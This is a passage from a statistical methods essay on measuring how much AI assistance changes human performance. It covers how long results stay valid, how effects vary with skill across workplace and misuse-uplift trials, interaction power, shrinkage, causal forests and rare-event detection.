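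Few AI tasks have enough trials for a calculation like that. A team can instead work through these steps:

1. Record the model version, the date, the participants, the training they had and the tools available to the comparison group.
2. Correct the estimate for publication bias if it comes from a selected set of results. A registered trial that reports its planned outcome needs no such correction.
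3. Project success with the aid and success without it separately, then subtract. This keeps a better model distinct from a better comparison group.
4. Build a low case, in which use declines and the comparison group catches up, and a high case, in which models and users improve.
5. Set the expiry date for when the high or low case would change the decision, and list events that would end the result's validity sooner.

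For a misuse trial the high case matters most. If u is the top of the current interval for uplift, L is the level at which the developer would act differently, and g is the fastest plausible growth per month, then the result expires after:

t = (L − u) ÷ g

Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet and 24% with the internet and a model, and the developer would add safeguards if uplift reached 15 points. With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval for uplift runs from about −4 to 12 points. With 1,500 in each group it runs from about 1 to 7. The expiry date depends on the size of the trial and on how fast uplift could grow:

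| People per group | Growth of 0.5 points a month | 1 point a month | 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1,500 | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |

A larger trial stays useful for longer because it rules out more high starting values. Using the central estimate of 4 points instead of the top of the interval would give 11 months at the middle growth rate for a trial of any size, which would be far too long for the small trial.

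The growth rate is the hardest number to find. Trials that randomly assign people to an older or a newer model can estimate it directly, and so can repeated trials with the same tasks. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute. Without trial evidence on growth, a team should stop relying on the result when a clearly more capable model comes out. It should also repeat the trial early if the developer loosens the model's safeguards or users discover a much better way to use the model.

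A firm deciding whether to buy a tool should look at the low case. If a pilot found a gain of 10 points and a quarter to a half of that gain remained after a rollout to all staff, the firm would get 2.5 to 5 points. These fractions come from the coaching and tutoring studies and may be too pessimistic for software, so the firm should replace them with its own figures when it can. It could get these by introducing the tool in randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the rest after six months.

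Expert forecasts can fill some gaps, but they need checking against results. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect of the government nudges, which was 1.4 points. The median forecast was 4 points, but 1.95 among people who worked on nudges professionally. People who know a programme well can still be wrong about it. Before returning to the Indian factories, Bloom and colleagues and their consultants predicted how many practices would survive, and on average expected a steeper decline than they found.

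## Choosing participants: how effects vary with skill

An aid's effect can also depend on who takes part. A chatbot may help first-year students a great deal and their professors not at all, so researchers have to decide whose uplift they want to measure. Skill can change the effect in at least three ways.

An aid can substitute for skill that a person lacks. A new support worker who has never fixed a login problem can copy the answer a veteran would have given. Novices gain most from this kind of help because experts already have the skill it supplies.

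Other help benefits skilled people most because it takes judgement to use. If a chatbot gives shopkeepers ten ideas and only three suit their shops, those who can pick out the three will gain, while those who try the rest may lose money.

A stream of suggestions from an aid may also interrupt experts' quick routines or lead them to accept something worse than their own work. Experts then gain nothing or perform worse, even if the same suggestions help beginners.

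### What research on teaching found

Psychologists looked for effects like these long before AI. In *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977), Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed research on whether the best way to teach depends on the student. They called this dependence an aptitude-treatment interaction. For example, a method might work better than ordinary lessons for able students but worse for weak ones.

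Few of the interactions appeared again when other researchers looked for them. The most dependable involved general ability. Able students tended to do relatively well when lessons left them to organise the material themselves, and weaker students when lessons were highly structured.

Small samples were one reason for the failures. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between two groups' effects as to detect an average effect of the same size. Researchers also tried many pairings of aptitude and teaching method, so some pairings would have seemed to work by chance. Cronbach came to suspect that the interactions themselves changed with the subject, the teacher and the period, so even a real finding in one school might fail in the next. The claim that AI helps novices most is of the same kind, and it deserves the same suspicion until it holds in several different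 trials.

One interaction with a better record is what Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller (2003) named the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who know more. In experiments with trade apprentices, beginners learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems. As the apprentices gained experience, solving problems became the better method. The usual explanation is that beginners have too much to hold in mind at once, and an example reduces the load. People who already know the method still have to read the example and reconcile it with what they know.

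Experiments on the expertise reversal effect measured what people learned, while most workplace trials of AI measure what people produce while using it. The effect is therefore a reason to look for harm to experts, but weak evidence that AI will make their work worse.

### Who gains more can depend on the scale

Suppose a model raises novices' success at a task from 10% to 30%, and experts' success from 60% to 85%. Which group gained more depends on the measure, because experts gained more in percentage points and novices gained more relative to their starting rate.

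| Measure | Novices, 10% to 30% | Experts, 60% to 85% | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 20 points | 25 points | Experts |
| Risk ratio | 3.0 | 1.4 | Novices |
| Fall in the failure rate | 22% | 63% | Experts |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 3.8 | Nearly equal |
| SD effect (bell curve assumed) | 0.76 | 0.78 | Nearly equal |

The odds ratio and the SD effect suggest that the model improved both groups' ability by about the same amount, from different starting points. One could also truthfully report that the model tripled novices' success and barely helped experts by comparison, or that experts gained more.

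An aid that multiplies everyone's odds of success by 3.8 takes people from 1% to about 4%, from 34% to 66%, and from 95% to 99%. People in the middle gain the most percentage points, even though everyone's odds rise by the same factor. So researchers can make novices or experts look like the main beneficiaries just by choosing an easier or harder task.

The risk difference is usually the right scale for a decision because it gives the number of extra successes per person who tries. The odds ratio or SD effect is a better guide to whether the aid works differently for different people. But if one group gains and the other loses, every scale in the table shows it, so a reversal is much stronger evidence that the effect varies with skill than a difference in the size of two gains is.

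### Ceilings and lucky scores

A ceiling effect occurs when people score so close to the maximum that an aid cannot raise their scores much. Suppose novices average 50 out of 100 and experts 92, and an aid improves everyone's work by the equivalent of 15 points. Novices rise to 65, but experts can rise by at most 8 points, so the test makes the aid look about half as useful to experts as it is.

Sometimes the ceiling is real, as when a support worker already solves every customer's problem and can improve only in speed. If the test is merely too easy, researchers can set harder tasks or also measure time. Ceilings are hard to confirm from small samples. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI help, while one with 15 years of experience and better initial scores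 did not. A ceiling might explain that, but so might almost any other difference between the two people. Their initial scores do show that more experience doesn't always mean more skill.

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem because it can create a false pattern. Any test score is partly luck. People with very low scores were, on average, unlucky as well as unskilled, so they tend to do better next time, and people with very high scores tend to do worse.

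Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores. People who scored 20 points below average will score about 10 below on a second test. If everyone takes the second test with an AI system that adds exactly 5 points, those who started 20 below average will seem to gain about 15 points, and those who started 20 above will seem to lose about 5. Anyone comparing the two tests would conclude that AI helps less skilled people and harms more skilled ones, even though it helped everyone equally.

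Researchers can avoid this by comparing people with and without the aid who had similar starting scores, since the luck in those scores tends not to last in either group. They can also group people by something luck does not affect, such as education or time in the job.

### Evidence that the weakest gain most

Early experiments with generative AI mostly found that it narrowed gaps between weaker and stronger performers. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of about 450 professionals doing writing tasks. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 SD and reduced time by about 0.83 SD, with larger gains for people who had done worse at first. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants. On tasks that suited the model, the weaker half improved by about 43%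 and the stronger half by 17%.

Those two percentages compare consultants with their own earlier scores, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates the difference. Measuring gains in percentages rather than points is less of a concern, because the stronger half would have gained more points only if their starting scores were over 2.5 times as high as the weaker half's. The consultants also did worse with AI on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, so the result applies only to work the model can do.

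*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm, most of them in the Philippines. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The firm introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and the researchers compared how each agent's performance changed after getting the assistant with changes among agents who did not have it. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant.

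With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more chats per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed. The best agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and had slightly less satisfied customers. The company that built the assistant had given extra weight to the best agents' chats in training, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it spread those agents' habits to the others, which would explain why the best agents had little to gain. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

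Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomized trial. The agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Comparing agents with their own past removes stable differences like that one, but it would not correct for the bias if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway.

Regression to the mean could also have widened the difference in gains between skill groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by plotting the results of weak, middling and strong agents, and found that all three groups improved. Regression to the mean therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still have inflated the gains of weak agents and reduced those of strong ones. The results by experience are more convincing, because luck doesn't affect how long an agent has been in the job. Agents in their first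 month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while those with over a year in the job gained nothing.

The experiment by Cruces and colleagues is the best recent test because it randomized access to AI and grouped people by education. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina read an email from a fictional boss, studied several documents and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant that used GPT-4.1. The more educated group had finished more than half of a degree, and the less educated group had finished less than half or had not started one.

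| Group | Gain from AI | Gap between groups without AI | Gap between groups with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 1.24 SD | 0.55 SD | 0.14 SD |
| More educated | 0.83 SD | | |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap between less and more educated people. Scores with AI stayed spread out rather than bunching near full marks, so a ceiling is unlikely to explain the result. Chat records showed that more educated people used the assistant somewhat better, for instance by writing more detailed requests, which may be why a gap remained. Both judgement and the replacement of missing skill therefore seem to have played a part, with replacement having the larger effect. On questions that everyone answered afterwards without AI, less educated people who had used it scored 0.17 SD higher than less educated people who had not, but 0.20 SD lower than more educated people who had used it.

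### When suggestions disrupt good workers

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in customer service. In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and drafted solutions at the start of each chat. On average, agents identified problems 8% faster, and ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem.

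The average concealed very different estimates for agents with different past ratings:

| Agents, by rating before the trial | Share of chats in which they used the AI | Estimated effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 |

Ni and colleagues attribute the losses among the best agents to disrupted routines. Agents handled two or three chats at once. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant had finished its part. They also used it less than weak agents did, so blind trust in its suggestions is an unlikely cause.

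Regression to the mean may account for much of this pattern, even though the trial was randomized. The analysis by fifths adjusts for each agent's usual rating and for day-to-day changes shared by all agents. It has no separate trend for each fifth, so it does not fully subtract the drift that weak and strong agents would have shown without AI. The estimate for the lowest fifth is almost the same as the raw rise in ratings among agents with the assistant, from 2.18 to 2.98.

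Agents had about 37 ratings each in the month before the trial, and single ratings had an SD of 1.8, so an agent's average could easily be off by 0.3 through luck. Even without AI, that would make the top fifth's average fall by about 0.15 the next month and the bottom fifth's rise by about 0.2. On these rough figures, luck could explain around half of the apparent loss at the top but only about a quarter of the gain at the bottom.

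The best agents' customers also returned with the same problem slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points, which is evidence of harm that doesn't depend on ratings. Luck is less likely to explain this increase, because nobody sorted the agents by that outcome. It's reasonable to conclude that the assistant helped weak agents and did little for strong ones, and that it may have done the strong ones some harm. Comparing agents with and without the assistant within each fifth would settle the question.

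In METR's first developer trial, AI also slowed skilled people doing familiar work. But returning developers appeared to be faster with newer tools in the follow-up, so AI may conflict with experts' routines only until the tools improve or people adapt.

### When the aid takes judgement to use

The clearest case of strong performers gaining while weak ones lose comes from small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in which Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser over WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. They detected no average effect on revenue and profit. Businesses that had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

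The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article about the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also points to the entrepreneur's judgement.

Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this result, because it would have the opposite effect, raising the results of weak businesses and lowering those of strong ones. The choice of scale cannot easily explain it either, because one group gained and the other lost. The role of judgement is less certain, because strong businesses probably also had more cash and customers, and good advice is easier to carry out with money to spend on it.

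AI narrowed performance gaps in a call centre but widened them among shopkeepers, possibly because the two groups needed help with different kinds of problems. The support agents had fairly standard problems, and the assistant had learned from colleagues who solved the same ones, so copying a suggestion was usually safe. A business owner asks questions with no standard answer, gets several plausible ideas, and may wait months to learn whether one worked. If this explanation is right, skill matters most when advice varies in quality and users get little feedback.

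Skill at using AI may matter separately from skill at the task. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were poor at this gained little or did worse. This evidence is weaker the more the measure of ability overlaps with the result, because anyone who does well with a model will look good at using it. Giving participants concept maps made their results more even, which suggests that some of the skill can be taught.

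Studies of programmers disagree about whether AI helps novices or experts more. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26% and less experienced developers gained more. They also describe a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, which found gains concentrated among the experienced. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but both findings may be correct for different tools and kinds of work. A model that completes short pieces of code supplies skill that juniors lack, while one that writes whole features leaves the user to decide what to build and to check the result, which takes experience.

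The pattern could therefore change again as models improve. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality doesn't necessarily rise or fall steadily as AI improves. If an AI can reliably do an entire task, everyone who gives it that task gets the same result, regardless of their own skill.

### Radiologists, and skill that predicted nothing

Sometimes neither skill nor experience predicts who gains. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to estimate how likely patients were to have various chest conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither, and measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

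The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They moved towards its answers, but not far enough. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-ray. The predictions helped when radiologists were unsure but did harm when radiologists were confident.

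Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 of the participants to study who benefited. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimated probability and the specialists' answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjusting for noise, they found that the effect varied between radiologists, with AI reducing error by 0.47 points in the half who responded best and increasing it by 0.36 points in the other half.

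Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain. When Yu and colleagues used all three to sort radiologists, those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09 points and those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07. Each figure was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but probably not one as large as the gap between the two halves.

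Poor unaided performance did not reliably predict gains either. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both a radiologist's unaided error and the benefit of AI, each extra point of error seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit. That result was highly significant, and on its own it would have suggested that AI helps weak radiologists most. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, a method called split sampling, the relationship was no longer significant.

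The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered much more. Radiologists improved by 0.68 points when the prediction was off by less than 20, and got worse by almost 17 points when it was off by more than 80, though such large mistakes were rare. Years of training did not protect radiologists from being misled by confident but wrong predictions. The AI gave only probabilities, with no explanation, so radiologists had little basis for deciding whether to believe it. A review of three-dimensional breast imaging, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, also found no significant improvement from AI help among either junior or senior radiologists.

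### Whom to recruit

There is generally good evidence that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones on well-defined tasks that the model does well. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended work and for diagnosis. Results from novices may not apply to experts, or the reverse.

The average effect in a mixed group also depends on the mix of skill levels, so the same aid can help on average in one trial and do harm on average in another. Researchers should therefore recruit the people the decision concerns. If it concerns both novices and experts, they should recruit enough of each to report their results separately.

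"Novice" and "expert" need definitions too, because the trials used these words, or similar ones, for very different people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used months in the job and past performance, Cruces and colleagues used education, and Otis and colleagues used how well a business was doing. All the agents in Alibaba's trial had been in the job for less than a year, so its "top performers" were talented newcomers. A short test of the task itself, taken without AI before random assignment, is usually a better measure of skill than a job title.

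If a misuse trial tests only novices and finds no benefit, the model could still help people with years of training. Novices far outnumber experts and lack the most skill, so a model that replaces skill could help many of them. But experts start closer to success, and on a hard task they may be the only people who can finish with modest help. They are also more able to notice when a model is wrong.

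## Estimating differences in effect between people

Once a trial includes both novices and experts, researchers can estimate the effect in each group and test whether the two effects differ. The usual tool is a regression with an interaction term:

Y = a + b·T + c·G + d·(T × G) + error

Y is a person's score, T is 1 for people with the aid and 0 for people without it, and G is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. The effect of the aid is b for novices and b + d for experts, so d, the interaction, is the difference between the two effects. If the aid raises novices' average score from 50 to 65 and experts' from 80 to 85, b is 15 and d is −10. With this coding, b is the effect for novices only, though people often misread it as the average effect.

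For pass-or-fail outcomes, analysts usually fit a logistic regression, which compares the groups' odds ratios instead of their gains in percentage points. Which group seems to gain more can depend on the scale, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

### Why separate tests mislead

To find out whether an aid helps one group more than another, test the difference between the two effects. It is a mistake to conclude that the groups differ because only one effect is statistically significant. Suppose novices gain 10 points and experts 6, each with a standard error of 4. The novices' gain is significant (p = 0.01) and the experts' is not (p = 0.13), but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which chance would easily produce (p = 0.48). Even if the aid helps both groups equally, and each test has a 50% chance of reaching significance,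 exactly one will be significant half the time. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95 per standard deviation, p = 0.02). In the AI group, the link was not significant (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.08). This difference in significance does not show that AI makes reasoning ability matter less, because the two odds ratios are almost identical and the interaction test gives p = 0.90.

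Researchers also need to name the groups in advance. If an aid affects everyone equally and researchers test 10 independent ways of dividing people, the chance that at least one test comes out significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Reporting only that division would make a chance result look like a real difference. Medical journals and the US drug regulator require researchers to register their subgroups beforehand. The practice is newer in other fields, although subgroup results are common there. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) found subgroup results in 76 of 189 randomized trials from leading economics journals.

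A real difference in the aid's effect between groups does not show what causes that difference. Researchers randomly assign the aid but not expertise, and experts may also be older, better paid or more used to the software.

### Why differences need much larger trials

Suppose N people take part, half of them novices and half experts, and half of each group gets the aid. Let σ be the spread of scores within each group. The average effect compares two sets of N/2 people, while the difference in effects combines four sets of N/4:

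SE(average effect) = √[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

SE(difference in effects) = √[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the average effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, also assumes that the difference is half the size of the average effect. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is then a quarter of the same ratio for the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the difference takes 4² = 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

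| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Average effect | Difference | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 points | 10 points | 16 times |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 40 points | 0 points | 20 points | 40 points | The same |

The assumption behind the factor of 16 is reasonable when an aid helps everyone to somewhat different degrees. When an aid helps one group and harms another, as the WhatsApp adviser did with Kenyan businesses, the difference between the groups is larger than the average effect, so a smaller trial can detect it.

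For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. A trial needs about 190 people to have that chance of detecting a rise in average success from 40% to 60%. It needs about 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting the difference between a 25-point gain for novices and a 15-point gain for experts. With only 190 people, it would have about a 10% chance of detecting that difference. Gelman also calculates that the statistically significant estimates would be, on average, more than three times the true difference.

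A trial with 110 participants, the median among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, could reliably detect a difference in effect between two equal-sized groups only if it was about 1.1 SD or larger. Cruces and colleagues found a gap of 0.41 SD between less and more educated people, in a trial with 1,174 participants. If only a tenth of the participants are experts, the sample must be nearly three times as large as with equal-sized groups to detect the same difference.

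The problem also arises when researchers extend an earlier result. Suppose a trial of 100 novices had enough power to find an effect, and researchers want to show in a new trial that the effect is 70% smaller among experts. By Data Colada's calculation, the new trial needs 800 people.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

With many groups, such as 20 offices or 50 developers, the largest estimated effect probably belongs to a group that was lucky as well as responsive. A hierarchical model corrects for this by treating the groups' true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulling each estimate towards the average:

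adjusted estimate = w × (group's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average effect)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups, and s is the standard error of a group's estimate. Suppose the average effect is 10 points, τ is 5, and one office's estimate is 25 points. If that estimate has a standard error of 10, w is 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 13 points. If the standard error is 3, w is about 0.74 and the adjusted estimate is about 21 points.

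The model needs enough groups to estimate τ. If the only groups are novices and experts, it has just two effects to work from, so the analyst's starting assumptions largely determine how far the estimates move. Shrinkage can also hide an exceptional group, because the model can't distinguish a small group with a huge true effect from one whose measured effect was large by chance. A safety team may care most about an exceptional group, so it should look at the top of the group's interval as well as the adjusted estimate.

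Hong and colleagues applied the same idea to tasks instead of groups of people. Few participants completed the trial's core sequence of three tasks, and the AI group's success rate on it was 0.79 times the internet group's. They then estimated the ratio at 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) with a hierarchical model that also used the trial's other results. Including those results reversed the direction of the estimate, and doing so is defensible only if AI's effects on the different tasks are related.

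### Letting software find the groups

Naming groups in advance prevents false discoveries, but researchers can then miss differences they did not expect. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024) describes a medical example. Studies had failed to detect an average effect of hospitalising suicidal patients on later suicidal behaviour, but a later observational study found that hospitalisation helped some patients and harmed others.

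Causal forests search for such groups automatically. The algorithm tries splitting people by each characteristic, such as age or test score, and keeps the split with the largest difference in estimated effect between the two sides. It repeats this within each side, producing a "tree" of small groups. The estimated effect in each final group is the average outcome with the aid minus the average without it. A forest averages the estimates from many trees, each built from a random part of the data.

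Splitting people into the groups that show the biggest differences in effect exaggerates those differences. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, avoid this with what they call honesty, which in its simplest form means using some people to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting confidence intervals are accurate in very large samples.

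Their simulations show that "very large" can mean more than 10,000. In one set, the effect rose steeply among people who scored high on two characteristics. With 10,000 people and only those two characteristics measured, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time. When six irrelevant characteristics were added, that fell to 73%. The forest averaged the people with the largest effects together with similar people whose effects were smaller, so it underestimated the largest effects. This error is a problem for studying misuse, because the people who gain most may be an unusual few with both high skill and experience of AI.

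Small trials are far below this scale. In a trial of 110 people, honesty means using half of the people's data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. Dividing the second half into four groups leaves about seven people with the aid and seven without it in each group, so every estimate is uncertain by about 1 SD either way. Dropping honesty would free up data but bring back the risk of exaggeration. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) left honesty out of its main simulations partly because honesty requires large samples. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) argues that honesty often makes estimates worse when differences are large and data plentiful, and that causal forests may not model differences reliably at all when the signal is weak.

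Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed a less ambitious method, which estimates effects for a few large groups instead of for each kind of person:

1. Split the participants at random into two halves.
2. Use any machine-learning method on the first half to predict who gains most, based on characteristics measured before the trial.
3. Apply those predictions to the second half, and sort its members into groups, such as fifths, from the smallest predicted gain to the largest.
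4. Compare people with and without the aid within each group.
5. Repeat with many random splits and report the median result, so that nobody can pick a convenient split.

Researchers can then compare the characteristics of the people who gained most and least. The predictions do not have to be accurate, because the estimates in step 4 come from randomized comparisons among people the software did not learn from. If the predictions are worthless, the effects will differ between groups only by chance. In a small trial, the method is therefore more likely to miss a real difference than to show one that doesn't exist.

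Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, use more of the data by rotating the parts, so that each person's results are used once to estimate the effects. They also provide a test of whether the groups' effects differ at all, and warn that the software may miss real differences when there are many characteristics and few people. In a trial of 153, each fifth would contain about 15 people with the aid and 15 without it. At success rates near 60%, each group's effect would be uncertain by about 35 percentage points either way. In trials of this size, testing one or two interactions named in advance makes better use of the data than either machine-learning method.

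### What share of people did the aid help?

Suppose 20% of people pass without an aid and 30% pass with it. Because nobody takes the test in both conditions, this 10-point average effect could come from different mixtures of people helped and harmed. The columns below show the two extremes:

| Type of person | Fewest people helped | Most people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 20% | 0% |
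| Passes only with the aid (helped) | 10% | 30% |
| Passes only without the aid (harmed) | 0% | 20% |
| Fails either way | 70% | 50% |

In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the aid and p₀ the rate without it, the share helped lies between these bounds:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The upper bound holds because everyone the aid helps must pass with it and fail without it. A larger trial would measure p₁ and p₀ more precisely but would not close the gap between the bounds. If the aid harmed nobody, the share of people helped would be exactly 10%, but several trials have found that AI makes some people's work worse.

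A good test of skill before the trial can narrow the range. Suppose it identifies a skilled fifth of participants, who pass 90% of the time with or without the aid, while the aid raises the pass rate of the rest from 2.5% to 15%. The overall rates are still 20% and 30%. But at most 10% of the skilled group can have gained, or 2% of all participants, and at most 15% of the rest, or 12% of all participants. The share helped must therefore be between 10% and 14%.

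A developer estimating the total number of successful attacks usually needs only the average effect, which already subtracts the people the aid harms. The share of people it helps becomes important if attackers can tell when the model is making their work worse and stop using it, because the increase in success could then be close to 30 points instead of 10.

### The best scores and the best people

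An aid can raise the top scores without helping the top performers. Suppose three people would score 40, 60 and 90 without an aid, and 95, 60 and 85 with it. The top score rises from 90 to 95, but the person who was best without the aid drops by 5 points, and the person who was weakest now has the top score. A trial that compares the highest tenth of scores in each group would detect the rise but not show who produced it.

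If the concern is how many people can reach a dangerous level of performance, the relevant scores are the top ones, whoever achieves them. To learn whether a model makes experts more capable, researchers must identify the experts before the trial and compare experts who have the model with experts who don't.

### When almost nobody succeeds

Suppose none of the 77 people in an AI group complete a dangerous task. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁷⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.8%. So the trial rules out rates above roughly 4% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives approximately the same limit. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 people without a success, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

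A rate of 4% would mean 400 successes in every 10,000 attempts, so "nobody succeeded" can be much less reassuring than it sounds.

Detecting a change between two low rates is harder still. Suppose a model raises the success rate fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. A trial would need about 2,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, or about 3,400 with the stricter tests that suit very small counts. Even with 2,900 per group, researchers would expect only about 3 successes without the model and 15 with it. With 77 per group, there is a 63% chance that nobody in either group would succeed.

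Researchers can test an easier version of the task and extrapolate to the hard one. The change from 0.1% to 0.5% is an odds ratio of about 5. If the same odds ratio applied to a task that 20% of people complete unaided, the model would raise success to about 56%, and fewer than 30 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. This approach assumes that the odds ratio is the same for both versions. The hard version may include a step where the model is useless, or one that people can complete only with the model, and testing the easy version would not reveal either.

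### What the 153-person trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped some participants more than others, but only on the cell-culture task, because too few people completed the later tasks. They planned most of these tests before they knew who was in which group. They added the analysis of YouTube searches later, and it is hard to interpret because having AI could change how much people search.

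The table shows each interaction as a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio of 0.68 means that the odds ratio for AI access was 32% lower for each additional SD of the characteristic. The last column, calculated from the interval widths, shows how far from 1 the true ratio would have to be for an 80% chance of detection.

| Characteristic | Estimated ratio (95% interval) | Reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|
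| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | Below 0.37 or above 2.7 |
| Prior experience with AI | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | Below 0.36 or above 2.8 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | Below 0.28 or above 3.5 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | Below 0.27 or above 3.6 |

The trial could have detected only very large differences in effect between people. About 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. If that rate were the same at every level of biology experience, a ratio of 0.37 would mean that AI raised success to about 86% among people 1 SD below average in experience and lowered it to about 45% among people 1 SD above.

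Hong and colleagues accurately report that they found no subgroups with substantially different effects, but this is very weak evidence that AI helped everyone equally. The estimates for experience with biology and with AI both suggest larger gains for less experienced people, though either could be due to chance. The range of experience was also narrow, since nobody could have more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Comparing participants by reasoning score has a further problem, because they took the test at the end of the study and only 127 of the 153 have a score.

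### Looking for differences in METR's late-2025 data

METR's second developer trial had more data per person, with 57 developers completing over 800 tasks. The estimated time savings were 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Judging by METR's intervals for the two estimates, the difference is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it (p = 0.3). If new developers truly saved 4%, returning developers would have had to save about 38% for the trial to reliably detect a difference. METR also recruited the new developers partly from smaller and less mature projects, so even a clear difference between the groups might reflect the code they worked on.

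In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for differences between tasks, grouping them by how much time developers forecast AI would save. AI cut completion time by an estimated 12% on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, and by an estimated 5% on other tasks. Forecasts made before randomization are a sound way to group tasks. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying alternatives, deliberately favouring larger differences, and gives no confidence intervals.

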